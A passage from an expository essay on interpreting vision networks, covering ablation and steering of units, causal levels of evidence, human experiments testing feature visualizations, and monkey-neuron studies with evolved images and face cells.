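| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Those 20 units were nearly enough to recognize ski resorts, and the network could hardly do so without them. Other classes gave similar results on average. This weakens Freiesleben's suggestion that removing all the units for a concept would probably do little harm. But the researchers ranked the units by how much damage removing them caused, not by what they appeared to detect, so the experiment shows that a small group of units is largely responsible for recognizing a class, but not what each unit represents.

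Removing units can also improve classification. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that such deletions had this effect. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing a tenth or a quarter of a layer's filters from VGG-19 worsened the results for most classes but improved them for some. One explanation is that classes compete. A unit that raises the scores for dogs makes the network more likely to call a wolf a dog, so removing that unit may help the network recognize wolves.

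*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found something similar when it removed connections instead of units. For a typical category, a circuit with 5 percent of the connections kept 85 percent of the full network's score on a measure of how well the circuit does the original output unit's job. The typical score peaked at 188 percent of the original with about 13 percent of the connections. The study suggests that the full network uses inhibition to manage competing pathways. If so, the pruned circuit shows which connections are sufficient for a category but does not work quite like the full network.

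A small effect from ablating a unit is harder to interpret because other units may do the same job. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, notes that networks that perform well on new images withstand ablation much better than networks that have memorized their training data.

In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos add that ablation only tests a network that learned with the unit in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. They therefore discouraged selectivity during training instead. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this made networks more robust to naturally occurring kinds of image corruption. These experiments are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that their network had developed a bed detector and relied on it to recognize bedrooms.

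### Steering a unit

Steering adds activity instead of removing it. If v is a layer's activity and d is the direction of a feature, the researcher replaces v with

v + αd

where α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. In 2025 Sonia Joseph and colleagues reported that only about 10 to 15 percent of sparse autoencoder features in CLIP could be steered reliably. A feature that resists steering may still carry information about an image, but its label then says little about what the network will do.

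Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used steering to find out what features mean in Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which combine an image network with a language model. They gave the model a plain white image, added one feature's direction at every position in the image network, and asked the model to describe the image. Like feature visualization, this method requires no photographs, but its descriptions, unlike optimized images, depend on what later parts of the model do with the feature.

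To score a description, Ferrando and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures from it and checked how often one of these pictures activated the feature more than a random photograph did, with 50 percent expected by chance.

| Basis for the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 67.5% | 65.5% |
| Top photographs, with active regions highlighted | 79.1% | 77.5% |
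| Top photographs and steering together | 83.8% | 83.3% |

Steering alone produced worse descriptions than photographs did, but combining the two improved the descriptions. Adding random directions of the same length gave much worse descriptions on every measure, so the language model's answers were not just plausible guesses. However, a description can score well without naming what the feature responds to. If the feature responds to fur and the description is "dog", the generated dogs will also have fur.

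Steering helped most with features for backgrounds. For one feature, the description based on photographs was a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, while steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with dark berries and no bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features for which the two methods differed most. In 125 of them, the descriptions based on highlighted photographs named an animal when the feature seemed to respond to the background. Hiding everything outside the active regions reduced this to 23 features in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. Because they selected the features for disagreement, the counts do not measure how common the error is, but they show that automatic descriptions still mistake background features for animal features and that masking the photographs can prevent many of these mistakes.

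### Effects through an inactive pathway

An intervention can change the output as predicted and still mislead researchers. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the activity along a direction may change the output by switching on a normally inactive pathway. Researchers may then conclude that the network uses that direction, although it plays no part in the network's normal operation.

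A layer with three neurons is enough to show how this happens. Let x be 1 if a photograph contains a dog and 0 if it does not, and suppose the neurons output

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

Later layers calculate a dog score of 2h₂ + h₃, so the first neuron doesn't affect it. The second neuron could affect the score, but its activation is zero for every photograph. Only the third neuron carries information about dogs to the output.

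Now suppose a researcher studies the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two neurons. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise, so the direction predicts dogs perfectly. To test whether the network uses it, the researcher takes a photograph of a dog and removes the activity along this direction. That means subtracting half of (1, 1, 0) from the activity:

(1, 0, 1) − (0.5, 0.5, 0) = (0.5, −0.5, 1)

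The intervention lowers the dog score from 1 to 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0, the same as for a photograph without a dog. The score falls because the intervention gives the second neuron an output that no photograph produces. The neuron that normally carries the information still has an output of 1. The direction nevertheless seems to pass both tests, since it carries the information and removing it lowers the dog score to 0.

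The researcher could discover this by changing the neurons separately. Setting the first to zero would have no effect, and the second is already at zero. Checking whether the altered activity stays within the range that photographs produce would also help. The same concern applies to steering on a white image, because no photograph would activate one feature equally at every position. Ferrando and colleagues' random directions show that the descriptions depend on the feature, but they don't show that the feature has the same effect when the model processes a photograph.

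### Which claims each test supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their tests allow. They sort causal questions into three levels proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and hold that evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. Their examples come from language models, but the levels also apply to unit 143.

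| Level | Test on unit 143 | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Compare its activations for photographs with and without dogs | The activation helps to predict whether there is a dog | Whether the network uses the activation |
| Intervention | Silence it for many photographs | Silencing it changes the labels for photographs like these | Whether it is the main mechanism, and whether the effect extends to other photographs |
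| Counterfactual | Lower its activation for the photograph of the spoon | A lower activation would have changed the label of this photograph | Whether the same is true of any other photograph |

The differences have practical consequences. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe could accurately read a concept from a model's activity, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behavior. In other cases, ablation suppressed a behavior on the test examples, but the circuit it identified was unreliable on other kinds of examples.

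Under this scheme, feature visualization intervenes on the image, so it provides no evidence about how a unit affects the output. Ablation and steering do provide that evidence, but they don't show what in a photograph normally activates the unit. A claim such as "the network uses this unit to detect fur" needs both kinds of evidence.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. A researcher can easily run a single photograph through the network again with a different activation and see what the network does. It is harder to know what the activation would be for the same spoon without its resemblance to fur. To find out, the researcher needs a second image of the spoon in which only the texture has changed.

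Even after an intervention, several explanations usually remain possible. Joshi and colleagues describe texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so no method can separate them. They compare this to telling a magnetized iron filing from an unmagnetized one, which is impossible by looking or weighing but easy with a magnet. Researchers likewise cannot tell by silencing unit 143 whether it represents dogs or fur unless they also have pictures of hairless dogs or of fur without an animal.

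## Experiments on what people learn from the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues hold that a person who understands a unit can predict its activation, and they proved that feature visualization cannot guarantee accurate predictions for every unit. The pictures might still help with units in real networks. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people the pictures and asking them to make predictions.

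### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units in the middle layers of a network. Participants saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, usually nine that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They also saw two new ImageNet photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. The references were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

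In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 72 percent correct for synthetic references and 91 percent for photographs. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, they were correct about 65 percent of the time if it was synthetic and about 73 percent if it was a photograph.

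The synthetic images therefore helped considerably, but photographs helped more, although Borowski and colleagues had included them only as a baseline. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had chosen as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting. The researchers were often surprised that participants had answered correctly, and could not tell how they had done it.

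One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage as references because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a unit is to know how it behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but the task did not require participants to identify what in an image the unit responds to, which is the main thing feature visualization is supposed to show. A participant can pick the new photograph of a bird on a branch without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

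### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that requires knowing what causes a unit's response. They reasoned that someone who knows this can predict how the response changes when part of the image is covered. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should lower its activation much more than covering the ears. Photographs of dogs give little help with this prediction because they show eyes and ears together, but a feature visualization that showed only eyes should help a lot.

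For each trial, the researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made copies with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, covering a different part of each. They tried every position and kept the copies with the highest and lowest activation. Participants had to choose the one with the higher activation. To avoid technical terms, the instructions described a machine that "favored" some images.

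The study involved 323 crowdworkers and two experts, the paper's first two authors. The main comparison used 50 crowdworkers for each type of reference image. Except in the condition without references, they had to get every trial in a practice set right before starting. Each then completed 18 real trials.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
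| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 percent for crowdworkers with synthetic images. All the references helped a little, none significantly more than the others. The experts' scores make it unlikely that the crowdworkers did poorly because they misunderstood the task or weren't trying.

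Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct | with explanation) − P(correct | without explanation)

which is 0.07 for the synthetic images here. The subtraction matters because people can do better than chance without any references. They can guess, for instance, that covering the main object will lower the activation more than covering the sky. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy with the main object visible would be right 63 percent of the time. Always choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less contrast would also score 63 percent. A participant who studied nine feature visualizations did only about four points better than either rule.

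The averages combine very different results for different units. People did well on a few units, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but scored at or just above chance on most and clearly below chance on one. They did better when the unit's activation differed more between the two copies.

The squares were also large, each covering about a sixth of an image at the network's usual input size. One square could hide a dog's eyes and snout together, so a participant who had learned from a visualization that only the snout mattered could not always use that knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that feature visualizations are no better than photographs for finding the important region of an image, but weaker evidence about finer distinctions, such as whether a unit responds to the shape of a snout or to its texture.

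### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used a network from 2014. Units in larger networks might be easier to understand, since with more units, each could respond to fewer things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating the two-photograph task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 crowdworkers. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million.

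None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for most networks. They did worse with synthetic images for every network tested with both. The researchers tested the two vision transformers only with photographs because they knew of no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them. One of the nine networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its synthetic images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, though far less than photographs did. This suggests that the clearer pictures such networks produce are also more informative.

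The researchers then made the ResNet-50 version of the task harder. They drew the strongly activating test photograph from around the 99th percentile instead of from the most extreme activations, so it still activated the unit more than about 99 percent of photographs did. The references stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and nearly to chance with synthetic ones.

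This result is more damaging to feature visualization than the comparison with photographs. It suggests that people learned something about a unit's most extreme responses and very little about the rest of its behavior. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered whether the test was unfair because a unit might respond to one thing at its maximum and another at lower activations. They found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images, and concluded that the weaker responses probably had the same cause. That doesn't necessarily follow, because two kinds of image can produce overlapping activations that add up to a smooth curve. Oikarinen and Weng's channel for snow and doglike animals shows that a unit's preferences can change with the level of activation. But if the preferences did change in this test, a picture of the maximum would still be a poor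 guide to the unit.

### A program that does the same task

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 in this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. For each of the two test photographs, the program calculates

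Δ = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

and then estimates the probability of a correct choice as

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(Δ₁ − Δ₂)])

where Δ₁ belongs to the photograph that really does activate the unit strongly and Δ₂ to the other one. The constant α comes from a small sample of human results. Suppose that the first photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the second has 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ₁ is 0.3 and Δ₂ is −0.1, and if α were 5, p would be about 0.88. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

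With photographs as references, the scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum that noise in the human results allows. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, then gave them to 236 new participants. As predicted, people did better on the easy units than on random ones, and worse on the hard ones.

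The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 had the highest score. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). The program also scored a ResNet-50 throughout its training. Its score was above chance before training, apparently because many of the untrained units responded to color. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the photographs and then declined.

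The program succeeds without describing what the unit responds to, because it only compares images. People may solve the task in the same way, so a high score doesn't show that they could say what causes the unit's response. A unit in an untrained network can also be fairly predictable, even though its weights are random. Training has not yet selected it for anything, so it represents nothing according to a theory that bases content on function. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel themselves warn that engineers might build networks that score well on the measure but are still hard for people to understand.

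Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the task. Participants who don't know what activates a unit may still answer correctly by noticing that one test photograph resembles the weak references and choosing the other. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it responds to. People were still right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer. Relative to the new baselines, ResNet-50 gained 23 points and the transformer about 26, which reverses their order. Borowski and colleagues' trials with a single strong reference had no weak references, so their 65 and 73 percent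 may be fairer estimates of what people learned from the images.

### Recognizing, matching and predicting

Newer methods produce more realistic pictures, and people prefer them. Görgün and colleagues tested their method, VITAL, with 58 volunteers. VITAL makes pictures by imitating the activations of real photographs. Participants saw the name of a class, such as a breed of dog, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's picture fitted it. They also rated how well pictures of middle-layer units matched pieces of photographs that strongly activated those units. Finally, they described pictures without seeing the class name, and a language program measured how close each description was to the correct name.

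VITAL scored highest in all three comparisons. In the two rating tasks, it received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the free-description task, the median similarity between people's descriptions and the correct name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL, on a scale where 1 means identical.

These tasks measure whether people can recognize an object in a picture and match the picture to photographs. Neither requires them to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Suppose that unit 143 responds to fur, and that most of its strongest photographs show dogs. One method produces a murky patch of fur with a few stray eyes, and another produces a realistic dog. More people will recognize the dog, and more will say that it matches the photographs. But if the researcher then asks whether covering a dog's face or its flank would lower the activation more, the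 realistic picture won't help them answer. It may even be worse than the murky patch, because it encourages people to choose the face. Realism makes a picture easier to recognize and match, but the picture improves prediction only if it distinguishes what causes the response from what usually accompanies it.

VITAL also has a built-in advantage in the matching task. For a middle-layer unit, participants judge how well its picture matches pieces of photographs, and these are similar to the pieces the picture was made to imitate. A good rating confirms that the method works as designed, but it is weak evidence that the unit responds to everything the picture shows.

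Görgün and colleagues ran a smaller test of prediction, in which 42 people completed a version of the occlusion task for ResNet-50. For nine middle-layer units, people answered correctly 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the older Fourier technique. These percentages correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL led MACO by only eight answers about nine units. Essentially the same Fourier technique gave 67 percent in 2021, which suggests that these trials were much easier. Görgün and colleagues do not report how people did with photographs or without references, so we don't know how much the pictures contributed to these scores.

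### Agreement and confidence

Researchers sometimes treat agreement between viewers as a sign that a picture is clear. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often two people give the same answer and p_e is how often they would do so by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Barez and colleagues list it separately from the usefulness of an explanation, and the occlusion experiment shows why.

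| Reference images | Agreement (κ) | Crowdworkers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.33 | 67% |
| None | 0.28 | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 0.14 | 67% |

People who saw photographs agreed with one another much more than people who saw synthetic images, but were right equally often. People who saw no references also agreed more than those who saw synthetic images, but were right less often. If chance agreement is 50 percent, a κ of 0.28 means that two people gave the same answer on 64 percent of trials. If people who were right 60 percent of the time had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on only about 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²), so they must often have made the same mistakes. Their answers also agreed fairly well with a program that predicts where people look, so one likely reason is that they all assumed the network responded to whatever caught their eye.

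Viewers share a language, a visual system and expectations about what networks detect, and any of these can lead them to the same wrong description of a picture. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when people give incompatible descriptions, at least some of them must be wrong.

People's confidence is also an unreliable guide to what they learn from the pictures. After their control experiment, Colin and colleagues developed two new tasks to compare sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, and analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a feature visualization made with MACO, nine photographs that activated the feature, and maps of where it was active in each photograph. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

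People were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average confidence of 3.68, but DINOv2 came last in both click accuracy and agreement between descriptions. People clicked most accurately on the features of an ordinary classifier of the same size. Features that were active in small, compact areas tended to be easier to locate and describe.

Colin and colleagues also scored how well each description fitted the image regions that activated the feature most. Across the six networks, this score tended to rise with agreement (a correlation of 0.80), so agreement may partly indicate quality, though six networks are too few to be sure. However, the score itself measures matching. The clicks come closer to testing prediction because people made them on a new photograph, but a person can click on the right part of a dog for the wrong reason. Since everyone saw the visualization, the photographs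 and the maps together, the study cannot show what the visualization added.

### The case for the defense

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that averages over random units are the wrong test. Researchers don't need every picture to be informative if they can find the ones that are, and all of these studies found large differences between units. The curve detectors show how informative the pictures can be in a good case. But it is hard to know in advance which units will have informative pictures. Borowski and colleagues' participants gained little advantage from the channels that looked easiest to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The automated score does pick out easy units, but mainly by using photographs, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found at most a moderate relationship between how easy a unit was with photographs and with synthetic images.

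Crowdworkers also get only nine images and a few seconds, with no information about the unit's layer or connections, whereas Cammarata and colleagues spent months on ten curve detectors. The experts in these studies did not do much better, but they saw the same few images, so their results show only that expertise doesn't help much under those conditions. More demanding tests are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people named a feature from five photographs that strongly activated it, then estimated how strongly it would respond to other image patches. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features.

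Researchers rarely rely on one method, so the occlusion experiment included a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. Participants did no better with the mixture than with either type alone. But the researchers kept the total at nine images, so adding four synthetic images meant removing four photographs. No one gave participants the unit's weights, its responses to drawings or the results of an ablation. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering and photographs together produced better descriptions than either alone, so feature visualization might also be more useful when combined with other methods.

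The experiments also tested people only on photographs in which the usual things appear together, with or without a square covering part of the image. Feature visualization is supposed to be most useful when those things appear separately. A better test would be to show people the pictures of unit 143 and ask them whether a hairless dog or the spoon activates the unit more.

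## Driving brains with synthetic images and electric current

Neuroscientists searched for images that excite single cells decades before anyone visualized a unit in a network. They cannot read a neuron's weights or compute its gradient, but their subjects are animals and people who see, so they can do tests that are impossible on InceptionV1. They can compare a cell's response with what people report seeing, and they can pass a current through a patient's brain tissue and ask the patient what changed.

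### Evolving images for one neuron

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran a form of activation maximization on monkeys. The only data their method, XDream, needs from a neuron is its firing rate. A generator trained on more than a million photographs builds each image from a list of 4,096 numbers. Most of the neurons were in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system where some cells respond to complex things such as faces and hands.

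Each experiment began with 40 random gray textures, each generated from a list of numbers. A monkey kept its eyes on one point while a screen flashed each image for a tenth of a second and an electrode recorded how much the neuron fired. The program kept the 10 lists whose images made the neuron fire most, and made 30 new lists by mixing successful ones and changing some of their numbers at random. The generator turned these 40 lists into the next set of images. The cycle continued for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking.

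Few of the resulting images showed anything a person could confidently name. For one neuron, three experiments all produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. The researchers also tested this neuron with 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that excited it most showed a monkey's head and torso. Another neuron's images had a black dot on a tan background, and a third's had a small black square. One recording site produced an image resembling a person in the mask and gown worn by the animals' caretakers.

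The evolved images were strong stimuli. In 46 experiments, Ponce and colleagues compared each site's highest response to evolved images with its highest response to natural ones. The response to evolved images was significantly higher in 24 experiments and significantly lower in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports about 250 more experiments on two monkeys. Near the start of the visual pathway, the final evolved images beat a set of reference images in 97 percent of experiments on one monkey and 89 percent on the other. In IT, the figures were only 61 and 55 percent. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had picked reference images that excited the site under study. The results show that well-chosen existing images can often match an evolved one.

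Ponce and colleagues checked the method on neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), which respond to edges at particular orientations. They could also measure each neuron's preferred orientation with striped patterns. The orientations in the evolved images agreed fairly well with those measurements, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the data.

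The researchers tested whether an evolved image could predict how IT neurons would respond to new photographs. They used a layer of the network AlexNet to find the photographs most similar to the evolved image, those of middling similarity, and the least similar. The neurons fired most for the similar photographs and less for the other two groups. People struggled to make this kind of prediction from feature visualizations when the photographs were not extreme. But the test was coarse, since it compared groups from the two ends and the middle of a collection of at least 60,000 photographs, and it relied on AlexNet to measure similarity.

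Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method on artificial networks, where they could compare its images with more than 1.4 million photographs. For the "goldfish" output unit, the best photograph produced an activation of 40.55, and XDream's image produced 72.42. Runs that started from different random images reached similar activations but produced dissimilar images. For units in late layers, an image halfway between two such results usually produced a weaker response than either, as one would expect if the activation has separate peaks.

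Rose and colleagues call the evolved images "prototypes" and describe them as pictures of the colors, shapes and textures that each site encodes. Ponce and colleagues more cautiously suggest that some of the images are unlike anything a monkey would normally encounter, and that a cell's response may carry information about an object without being a faithful likeness of it.

### Images that excite face cells

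Some IT neurons fire more for faces than for other things, and neuroscientists call them face cells. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, asked whether images evolved for these cells look like faces. They measured each cell's selectivity as

(r_f − r_n) / (r_f + r_n)

where r_f is its average firing rate for faces and r_n its average for other objects, after subtracting its background rate. They counted a cell as a face cell if it scored above 0.5, which means that it fired more than three times as much for faces. They had 39 images evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for cells that fired more for other objects. The images evolved for face cells excited them about as strongly as photographs of faces did.

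The generator cannot produce realistic photographs, so even a perfect face from it might look odd. As a control, the researchers had the generator imitate photographs of faces as closely as it could. They showed all the images to people online and asked whether each contained a face. In a separate experiment, people rated the images from 1 to 5 for how facelike they were.

| Images | "Yes, there is a face" | Average rating |
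|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| The generator's imitations of face photographs | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator's style therefore explains only part of the low scores. The face cells' images were related to faces, but most people did not see a face in them. When people described these images in one word, the most common answer was "monkey", at 14 percent, and only 4 percent said "face". When they chose from five labels that included "face", they picked it 44 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the other cells' images.

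With natural images, people's ratings of how facelike an image looked helped predict the cells' firing, with an average correlation of 0.44 for face cells. But the evolved images made the cells fire strongly despite getting low ratings. A researcher who used only natural images could reasonably have concluded that the cells respond to how facelike a thing looks.

Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells are tuned to visual features that usually go with faces, rather than to faces as a category. Their argument assumes that a cell representing faces would respond only to faces. That is too strict, because a cell could represent faces and still respond to other things by mistake, just as a smoke alarm signals smoke even though steam can set it off. The evolved images may be to face cells what the striped rod is to gull chicks, a strong trigger that the animal never had reason to learn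 to ignore. The experiment is good evidence about which patterns excite the cells, but whether their response to such a pattern is an error depends on how the rest of the monkey's brain uses that response.

Bardon and colleagues acknowledge that monkeys might see these images as more or less facelike than people do, but nobody tested how the monkeys saw them. An experimenter could train a monkey to press one button for faces and another for everything else, then show it the evolved images. If it pressed the face button, that would suggest that later stages of its brain treat the cells' firing as a sign of a face.

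### Face cells and illusory faces

Evolved images are strange, so evidence from ordinary photographs is useful. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, recorded from eight monkeys while showing them 100 photographs of objects with illusory faces and 100 of matching objects without them. Face cells responded more to the illusory faces, as did the face regions of human brains in Wardle and colleagues' experiment.

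Some of the objects look much more like faces than others, but Sharma and colleagues found that people's ratings of this explained at most about 2 percent of the variation in the cells' responses. The cells are therefore not detecting the same face that people see.

The researchers then cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the pieces, which keeps the parts of the illusory face but destroys its layout. People's average rating for a set of 34 illusory faces fell from 7.2 to 1.8 out of 10. The researchers also showed the quarters that contained the "eyes" on their own. To compare people with cells, they used d′, the difference between the average responses to illusory faces and to matching objects, divided by the standard deviation.

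| Share of the original d′ that remained | Central IT cells | Anterior IT cells | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled quarters | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| "Eye" quarters alone | 75% | 78% | 16% |

(The figure for people's ratings of shuffled pictures covers those who said they had never mentally put the pieces back together.)

The cells therefore responded mostly to parts such as dark holes and round spots, which people see as eyes only when the rest of the face is in place. A model fitted to the cells' responses to ordinary objects, with no real or illusory faces among them, also predicted how strongly each cell would favor illusory faces (correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 in the two regions). Layout also mattered, since shuffling weakened the cells' preference. But shuffling also weakened the responses of cells that were not selective for faces, so much of the loss may have been unrelated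 to faces.

Realistic pictures of macaques gave a similar result. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes an experiment in which researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between the pictured individuals. The neurons mostly responded to single local features and showed little sensitivity to particular combinations.

People and face cells thus pick out many of the same photographs for different reasons. Someone who looks at the photographs that most excite a cell and concludes that it responds to faces will often predict correctly which other photographs excite it, but still be wrong about why. Someone who sees a face in a unit's feature visualization could make the same mistake, because their visual system supplies the layout, while the unit may respond only to the dark spots.

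### One neuron, two generators

Every evolved image also depends on the generator. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured how much by running two XDream searches on the same neuron at the same time, each with a different generator. DeePSim, the type of generator used in the earlier experiments, tends to produce textures without whole objects. BigGAN produces realistic pictures centered on an object. They randomly mixed the images from the two searches so that a change in the monkey's alertness would affect both equally.

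At one recording site in posterior IT, the texture generator started from shapeless patterns and ended with a brown curved surface. The object generator started from something like an alpaca and ended with a birdlike creature on grass. The two final images produced about the same firing rate. A researcher who used only one generator might have reported a detector of birds or of brown curves, depending on which one they used.

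The generator also affected whether the search succeeded. Wang and Ponce counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level.

| Brain area | Successful searches with textures | Successful searches with objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1, at the start of the pathway | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, in the middle | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

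The object generator's first images excited V1 neurons more than the first textures did. Its failures there came from not improving on those images, probably because changing one kind of animal into another is a poor way to adjust the angle of an edge. In posterior IT, both generators worked about equally often and reached similar firing rates. A preference for textures or objects can thus reflect how easily a generator makes the pattern a cell responds to.

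Wang and Ponce considered two explanations for one neuron having two such different images. The neuron might respond to unrelated things, as unit 55 does to cats and cars, or the images might share a small feature. They favor the second explanation. For example, the bird's neck has a curved edge like the one in the brown surface. To test this across neurons, they mapped which parts of the images best accounted for the firing. The two maps for one site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with almost zero for maps from different sites. When they used a network to compare the images, pairs for the same site scored 0.414 for similarity and mismatched pairs scored 0.397. These differences are statistically reliable but small. A shared feature probably explains some of the response, but there may also be a second cause.

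A single score per image also hides changes over time. The researchers averaged each neuron's firing from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. In that window, the posterior IT neurons responded more to the evolved textures at first, and more to the evolved objects from about 110 milliseconds. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) reports that another laboratory found a related switch in face cells, which first responded to faces and inanimate objects alike, then to specific facial features. If what a cell responds to changes within a fifth of a second, an image evolved for its average firing may be a compromise between the early and late responses.

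Wang and Ponce note that their two generators differ in design and training as well as in the images they tend to produce, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered. When they ran the same comparison on artificial networks, the texture generator produced higher activations in every layer, including the last, where each unit stands for a kind of object. Posterior IT did not show this bias, which is a reason to be cautious about applying conclusions about pictures from networks to brains, or from brains to networks.

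### Visualizing a model of the brain

A facelike picture may owe its face to the generator, so Bladon and Bent did without one when they visualized TRIBE v2. This model takes the internal activity of a network trained on video and predicts what a brain scanner would measure at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. Because it is a program, they could compute gradients and use ordinary feature visualization. For each of seven brain regions, they maximized

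(average predicted activity in the region) − (average predicted activity elsewhere)

with a small penalty to discourage fine-grained noise. They subtracted the activity elsewhere because an image that simply excites the whole cortex would say little about one region.

The pictures for the early visual areas showed small edges and swirls, which grew larger from V1 to V4. Those for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and jaws. Those for a region known to respond to scenes showed only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent do not interpret as buildings or landscapes.

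| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.02 |
| Line drawing of a face | +0.04 |
| Photograph of a face | +0.08 |
| Optimized image | +0.34 |

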